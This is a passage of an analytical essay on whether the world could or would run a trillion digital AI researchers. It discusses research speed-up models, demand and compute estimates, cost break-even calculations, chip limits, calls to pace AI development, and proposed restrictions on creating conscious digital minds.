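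He also argues that the number of experiments matters, rather than the amount of computing. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. A skeptic might reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count. Davidson answers that the largest models have grown faster than the supply of chips, so the world can run far fewer of those experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving.

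Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, partly because he finds a maximum speed-up below 10-fold implausible. This is his weakest argument, since he and the skeptics disagree about whether such a low ceiling is plausible. His other arguments are stronger, but some have little bearing on the effect of adding more researchers. For example, he correctly points out that the economic estimates don't cover workers becoming smarter, but this doesn't show that a trillion equally smart copies would be useful.

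Data on AI companies' spending are also inconclusive, because computing and researchers look like good substitutes if computing is measured as a total, but poor ones if it is measured as the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software explosion, meaning a 100,000-fold gain in effective training computing in under a year without more hardware.

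The speed limits apply only if the amount of computing stays the same. A world with a trillion digital researchers would have far more computing than there is today and could use some of it for experiments. If computing for experiments grew as fast as the number of researchers, it wouldn't be a bottleneck in this formula, though duplicated effort and harder ideas would still slow progress. The owners of the chips would have to choose between running more researchers and giving existing ones more computing for experiments.

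Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five AI researchers, all current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined that every employee had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while computing for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in research labor would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast.

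In the research equation, their answers correspond to a λ between about 0.1 and 0.44. At those values, 100,000 times as much labor would make progress 3 to 160 times as fast. If ρ is −0.2, in the middle of the interviewees' range, Davidson's formula gives a 10-fold speed-up for 900 times as much labor.

Most of the five interviewees thought the time and computing needed for experiments would be the main constraint. One said their field already had a backlog of experiments to run. Small experiments would speed up most, because writing the code takes much of the time, but some techniques work only on large models. The interviewees disagreed about how much AI could gain by designing better experiments, and they stressed that they were uncertain. The sample was small, and it may be biased because all five came from the interviewers' professional networks.

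### Mathematics, software, chemistry and medicine

The speed-up would vary by field. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones identifies three main influences: the share of research tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow progress. In the simplest case, where tasks follow one another, AI that instantly does half the work makes a project twice as fast, and AI that instantly does 99% of the work makes it 100 times as fast.

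Mathematics should benefit most, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, teamwork helped most on a task of this kind. The best of 100 separate agents averaged 19 out of 100, compared with 55 for the best of ten teams. Mathematicians still have to prove some results before they can build on them, so a trillion researchers couldn't do everything at once, even in mathematics.

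Software is similar when a test takes seconds. A programmer can try thousands of small changes in parallel and keep the ones that work. But training a large AI model can take months, so AI research is slower to check than most programming.

Chemists can replace some experiments with simulations, if they have enough computing, and can learn more from old data. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, far more than laboratories could have measured. But someone still has to make a new molecule to find out whether it works, so the number of laboratories limits how many ideas chemists can test. One of the AI researchers Forethought interviewed made the same point about robotics and fusion reactors, and suggested using extra brainpower to design laboratories that produce results faster.

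*ENPIRE* (2026) describes AI agents doing physical research in parallel on a small scale. Each agent controls a robot and tests a different way of training it, and the agents copy each other's successful methods. Adding pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable method. A trillion researchers working this way would need a trillion robots, so physical research could keep up with the number of researchers only if there were an industrial explosion.

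Medicine would probably speed up least. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, no matter who designs it. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that approvals for research on people and animals take many months, as do legal agreements to share data and samples. Digital researchers will still need permission to test drugs on people. Training a human scientist takes years, and visa delays can add months, though digital researchers won't need visas.

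Some of these delays come from rules that governments could change. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the first COVID vaccine in the United States. An important meeting about authorizing it took place almost a month after the company announced the results of its final trial, possibly because the regulator had to give at least 15 days' notice. An earlier meeting would have helped, but it wouldn't have shortened the trial.

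More researchers could still make each trial more useful. If they doubled the proportion of drugs that succeed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many treatments. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work planning the best experiments. With a trillion researchers and a million trials, each trial could have a million planners, but most of them would probably run out of useful work after the first few weeks.

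MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a century of progress in a decade is possible even if some fields are slow, because overall progress is an average across fields. Enough progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for none in medicine. That seems right if progress means new knowledge. But A in the research equation measures what the economy can produce, and a new theorem or algorithm often raises A only after people have built and tested something with it.

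## Would there be enough demand for a trillion minds?

A trillion minds would be about 100 for every person the United Nations expects to be alive in 2100. Nobody has time for 100 digital companions, so most of them would have to do work that doesn't depend on human attention. Research is a strong candidate. But at today's costs the world couldn't pay for a trillion digital researchers, even if each one produced more value than it cost.

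### Demand, use by use

Shiller estimated how many digital minds people will want by 2050 in a report for the research organization Rethink Priorities. He lists five traits of a digital mind: consistent goals, a stable personality, general intelligence, the ability to act in a complex environment, and the ability to learn and change.

He considers 17 uses, from virtual friends to military drones. For most of them, a program runs the same calculation many times with randomly drawn values:

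1. Choose the year when the first good product goes on sale, or assume that it never does.
2. Choose the number of possible customers and the fraction who buy at first.
3. Let the product spread each year until it reaches a maximum share of those customers.
4. Multiply by the number each customer owns, and by the fraction of products that have enough of the five traits.

Shiller gives a 50% chance that nobody ever makes a good robot pet. If someone does, Shiller expects it to arrive between about 2028 and 2032. Shiller also estimates that 5% to 25% of pet owners are possible customers, and that 10% to 30% of those will eventually buy one.

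These are his largest categories in 2050, plus researchers:

| Use | Median | Average | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters living in simulated worlds | 0 | 3.6 billion | 31 billion |
| Role-play partners and game characters | 119 million | 2.5 billion | 22 billion |
| Personal assistants or tutors | 808 million | 1.4 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Employees | 0 | 1.3 billion | 9.9 billion |
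| Virtual friends | 170 million | 1.1 billion | 8.2 billion |
| Researchers | 372,000 | 862 million | 6.0 billion |
| All uses | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

Assistants and tutors share a row because Shiller prints identical figures for both. This is apparently a mistake, since the totals add up only if the figures for one are much smaller.

At the median, nearly all the minds are assistants, tutors, companions and game characters. Today's chatbots already do some of this work, so a market for better ones seems likely. On average, though, the two kinds of simulated character make up half the total, and employees and researchers make up just over a sixth.

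The median and the average differ so much because some uses are unlikely but potentially huge. If a use has a 40% chance of employing 3 billion minds and a 60% chance of employing none, its median is zero and its average is 1.2 billion. Shiller adds up the medians of the individual uses to get his overall median, which probably makes it too low. With four independent uses like the one above, the medians add up to zero, but there is an 87% chance that at least one use employs 3 billion minds.

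Even the upper estimate is less than a tenth of a trillion, and it assumes that every use reaches its upper limit at the same time. Virtual friends can't make up the difference. Shiller expects each one to be active for about six hours a week, because people don't spend much longer than that with their friends. Someone with 100 virtual friends would need 600 hours a week, but a week has only 168. Each friend would be a stored file the rest of the time, so a trillion of them would mean only about 36 billion running at once.

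### His figures for researchers and employees

Shiller expects AI employees and AI researchers to work around the clock. He assumes that employees think at human speed and researchers at ten times human speed, so the smaller group does more work:

| | Researchers | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Average number in 2030 | 569,000 | 6.6 million |
| Average number in 2040 | 52 million | 539 million |
| Average number in 2050 | 862 million | 1.3 billion |
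| Full-time human equivalents in 2050 | 36 billion | 5.3 billion |

His upper estimate for 2050 is 6 billion researchers, who would match the hours of about 250 billion people. That is a quarter of the way to a trillion human-equivalent researchers.

The estimate for AI employees starts from the number of companies with white-collar workers. Shiller expects AI employees to be more efficient than people, so a company would need fewer of them for the same work. But they would also be cheaper, so the company might want much more work done. Which effect is larger depends on how much useful work companies currently leave undone because of its cost.

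Most of the doubt behind the low medians is about personality. Employees and researchers both score 9 out of 15 on the five traits, with low scores for goals and personality, moderate scores for acting and learning, and a high score for intelligence. Shiller's formula therefore rates them 36% as "minded" as a system with a perfect score. A company might automate all its research with specialized programs that have no lasting identity, and Shiller wouldn't count them. If a digital mind is any software that can do a person's thinking work, these programs count, and the median for researchers should be much higher than 372,000.

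He also weights each population by its active hours and its score. Virtual friends and robot pets then rank highest at the median. At the mean, researchers move up to about the same level as the characters in simulated worlds, because a researcher does ten years of thinking each year.

### How many minds the chips could run

Shiller's second method estimates the number of digital minds from the supply of computing, without considering customer demand. He projects the world's total computing capacity, assumes that some share of it runs digital minds, and divides that share by the computing one mind needs. The table shows his results for 2050 if a mind needs 1.4×10^12 FLOP/s, which is enough for Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023, to process 100 tokens a second.

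| Scenario | Total FLOP/s | 0.01% runs minds | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | 1.0×10^23 | 7 million | 74 million | 740 million | 7.4 billion |
| Rather conservative | 2.0×10^24 | 142 million | 1.4 billion | 14 billion | 142 billion |
| Moderate | 3.3×10^25 | 2.3 billion | 23 billion | 232 billion | 2.3 trillion |
| Rather optimistic | 4.0×10^26 | 28 billion | 284 billion | 2.8 trillion | 28 trillion |
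| Highly optimistic | 3.1×10^27 | 222 billion | 2.2 trillion | 22 trillion | 222 trillion |

His headline optimistic figure is 284 billion, but several other cells are above a trillion, and one reaches 222 trillion. Those depend on either a larger share of the computing than the 0.001% to 0.1% he considers likely, or his fastest growth in chips. If each mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s, as the brain-based estimate suggests, no scenario reaches a trillion by 2050, and the highest figure is 311 billion.

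The shares are little more than guesses, as Shiller acknowledges. He thinks 10% might be right if imitating human brains turns out to be one of the best ways to build general AI. A share of 0.001% might be right if a few minds supervise specialized tools that use nearly all the computing.

"Trillions of Digital Minds Doing Science and Engineering by 2100" concludes that demand will probably limit the number of minds before computing does. In the moderate scenario, a ten-thousandth of the world's computing could run 2.3 billion minds at once, while the median demand is for 1.3 billion, many of them idle most of the time. If people wanted more minds, companies could buy more chips or give minds a larger share of existing ones.

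That argument is convincing for friends and assistants, but much weaker for researchers, because computing could run out before demand for research does. The rough guess for an AI researcher is 5×10^14 FLOP/s, about 360 times as much computing as the small model needs. Running his average of 862 million researchers at ten times human speed and 20% utilization would take about two-thirds of all the computing in the moderate scenario.

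But his chip forecasts already look conservative. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world will have about 2.2×10^24 FLOP/s by the end of 2030, twice his most optimistic figure for that year.

### Is the demand for research unlimited?

Shiller suggests that fields such as mathematics and biochemistry could use virtually unlimited computing. People have limited time to spend with digital friends and tutors, but a chemist can always test another molecule. If minds become very cheap, he expects the vast majority to do research, planning and similar work.

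Even if there is more to discover, there will be demand for it only if someone wants the next discovery more than anything else the money could buy.

An H100-equivalent that sells for $28,000 and lasts five years costs roughly $6,200 a year, including electricity. A digital researcher uses 2.5 H100-equivalents and works as many hours as 4.2 people, so each full-time equivalent costs about $3,700 a year. This excludes model training, experiments and profit for the chips' owner.

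Now suppose that today's 12 million researchers are responsible for all technological progress, which raises world output by about 1.25% a year, or $1.5 trillion. The gains last, so value each year of progress at 20 times that amount, or $30 trillion. The average researcher then produces $2.5 million of value a year. Because of diminishing returns, one more researcher adds less than the average. If quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the rate of progress, the next one adds $1.25 million, and this falls by half each time the number quadruples. An extra researcher stops being worth the cost at this number:

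> break-even number = 12 million × ($1.25 million ÷ yearly cost of one researcher)²

At $3,700 each, the answer is about 1.4 trillion. But small changes to the assumptions matter a great deal, because the formula squares them:

| Cost of a full-time equivalent | Share of the value the buyer gets | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|
| $3,700 | All | 1.4 trillion |
| $3,700 | One-tenth | 14 billion |
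| $19,000 | All | 52 billion |
| $190,000 | All | 520 million |

At current prices, Li and Bye's revenue estimates imply the two higher costs. The second row may be the most realistic for a private company, since competitors and customers get much of the benefit of a discovery. Governments could fund research whose benefits spread widely, as they do now.

The result depends even more on how quickly returns diminish. If 100,000 times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast, the break-even number at $3,700 falls to about 5.5 billion. If returns diminish more slowly, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, it is far more than a trillion.

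A bigger problem with the first row is that paying $3,700 a year for each of 1.4 trillion researchers would cost about $5 quadrillion a year, more than 40 times what the world produces. They might eventually be worth the money, but nobody could pay for them until then. For 1% of today's world output to cover a trillion full-time equivalents, the cost of each would have to fall to about $1.20 a year.

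The calculation also ignores that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. That would soon give chip owners a reason to move some of those researchers to other work.

Competition could increase demand. If the first company to find a drug gets the patent, two companies might each put a million researchers on the same disease, even though the second million adds little for patients. Rival armies might also duplicate each other's research. Hanson's argument that people keep adding copies until wages approach the cost of hardware applies here too, because each buyer considers only whether one more copy pays for itself.

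So research seems to be an exception to Shiller's conclusion that human needs limit the number of minds. The limit on the number of researchers depends on how their cost compares with what buyers can gain from their work.

### Fewer, larger or faster minds

Even if people wanted a trillion researchers' worth of work, they might not run a trillion minds to do it. Shiller notes that research might favor fewer, more sophisticated minds, whereas virtual friends could be fairly simple.

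Suppose a small model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem, and a computer can check any proof. The chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 63%. A larger model that uses 100 times as much computing per attempt is the better choice if its chance is above 63%. If the small model's chance is 5%, a hundred attempts succeed more than 99% of the time, and the larger model could do little better. If the small model has no chance of proving the theorem, running more copies of it doesn't help.

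Copies therefore work best when a small model can sometimes do the task and good answers are easy to recognize. A larger model is better for problems that the small one never solves, or when checking 100 answers would take more work than producing them. A longer attempt helps when each step depends on the one before, because 100 copies that each work for an hour can't do the hundredth step of a long argument unless they build on each other's work.

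The evidence so far doesn't clearly favor more copies, larger models or longer thinking time. Extra copies eventually added little in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and so did extra hours in *ResearchGym*. But longer answers often make reasoning models more accurate. None of this evidence directly compares the three approaches on long research projects with the same computing budget.

A company that wants a result before its rivals will prefer one fast researcher who finishes in a month to ten slower ones who need most of a year. A smaller team also spends less time explaining its work to new members. But slower minds are cheaper to run because more of them can share each read from memory, and speed is wasted on a researcher who is waiting for a chemical reaction to finish.

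These choices can greatly change the number of minds. With 10^27 FLOP/s, the world could run a trillion minds at 10^15 FLOP/s each. If their owners chose models that need ten times as much computing and ran them ten times as fast, there would be only 10 billion. If small models like Llama-2 7B were good enough, there could be about 700 trillion. Shiller also considers a world in which a few AI overseers manage huge numbers of specialized tools. That world could do as much research as one with a trillion minds, but with very few minds.

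### Limits on computing

Governments could also keep the number of minds down, but they would have to limit the total supply of chips or how much computing a company may use to run agents. Limiting the size of training runs wouldn't directly reduce the number, because a company can run as many copies of a finished model as its chips allow.

A limit on chips might be enforceable, since few companies make them and huge data centers are hard to hide. It would also give everyone else time to adapt. But it would slow medicine and clean energy along with everything else, and any country that refused to join could gain a large advantage.

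Better software would gradually weaken the limit. Suppose the world stopped at 53 million H100-equivalents, about what it would have at the end of 2026 if sales keep growing at their recent rate. Those chips could run about 21 million digital researchers. Running a trillion on them would require cutting the computing each researcher uses by a factor of about 47,000, to roughly 10^10 FLOP/s. That is enough for a model with 500 million active parameters to write ten tokens a second. A model that small would have to be extraordinarily capable to do a scientist's job, so a strict and lasting limit could probably keep the number of digital researchers below a trillion.

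### Calls to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

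Supporters of slowing down can argue that every copy of a model shares its faults, so it is better to find them before millions of copies are running. Opponents can reply that careful companies would fall behind careless ones, and that people would wait longer for useful discoveries.

A short delay would hardly change the population in 2100. If growth in computing stopped for five years, the annual growth rate needed to reach a trillion minds would rise only from about 16% to about 17%. A pause would make a large difference only if it led to permanent rules.

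### Restrictions on creating minds

Some people want to restrict AI that might have experiences. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has argued for a global moratorium on creating artificial consciousness because it could suffer. Shiller thinks laws or social taboos against very person-like AI are possible.

The case for caution is stronger because digital minds can be copied. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions on the subject, warns that if companies have a reason to build conscious AI, its population could explode. Developers might make billions of copies before anyone found out whether the first one was suffering.

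The main difficulty for a ban is that there is no agreed test for consciousness, so regulators might forbid harmless programs and allow harmful ones. A ban would also prevent good lives. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2021), describes possible minds with enormous happiness and superhuman understanding. Some might be what the philosopher Robert Nozick called utility monsters, beings that gain far more from resources than everyone else loses by giving those resources up. A handful of such minds might have stronger moral claims than billions of ordinary ones, so a limit on the number of minds could fail to address the cases that matter most.

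The cost of a ban depends on how useful consciousness is. *Digital Minds* suggests that the designs that produce it may have little or no commercial value, so companies might lose very little. But it points out that some leading AI researchers are trying to make AI more capable by adding features associated with consciousness, such as a "global workspace" in which different parts of a system share information.

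Legal protection for digital minds looks unlikely now. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* argues that this could change quickly if there were a prominent incident, if AI systems persuaded people on a large scale, or if AI companies campaigned for it. It also predicts that some people who work on other AI risks will oppose the cause because it might draw attention away from those risks.

Even a strict law might not reduce the number of digital researchers much. Shiller notes that companies selling AI workers have good reason to avoid making them seem like slaves, and research doesn't obviously require a personality or lasting desires. If a law covered only person-like AI, companies could leave those traits out and run as many researchers as before.
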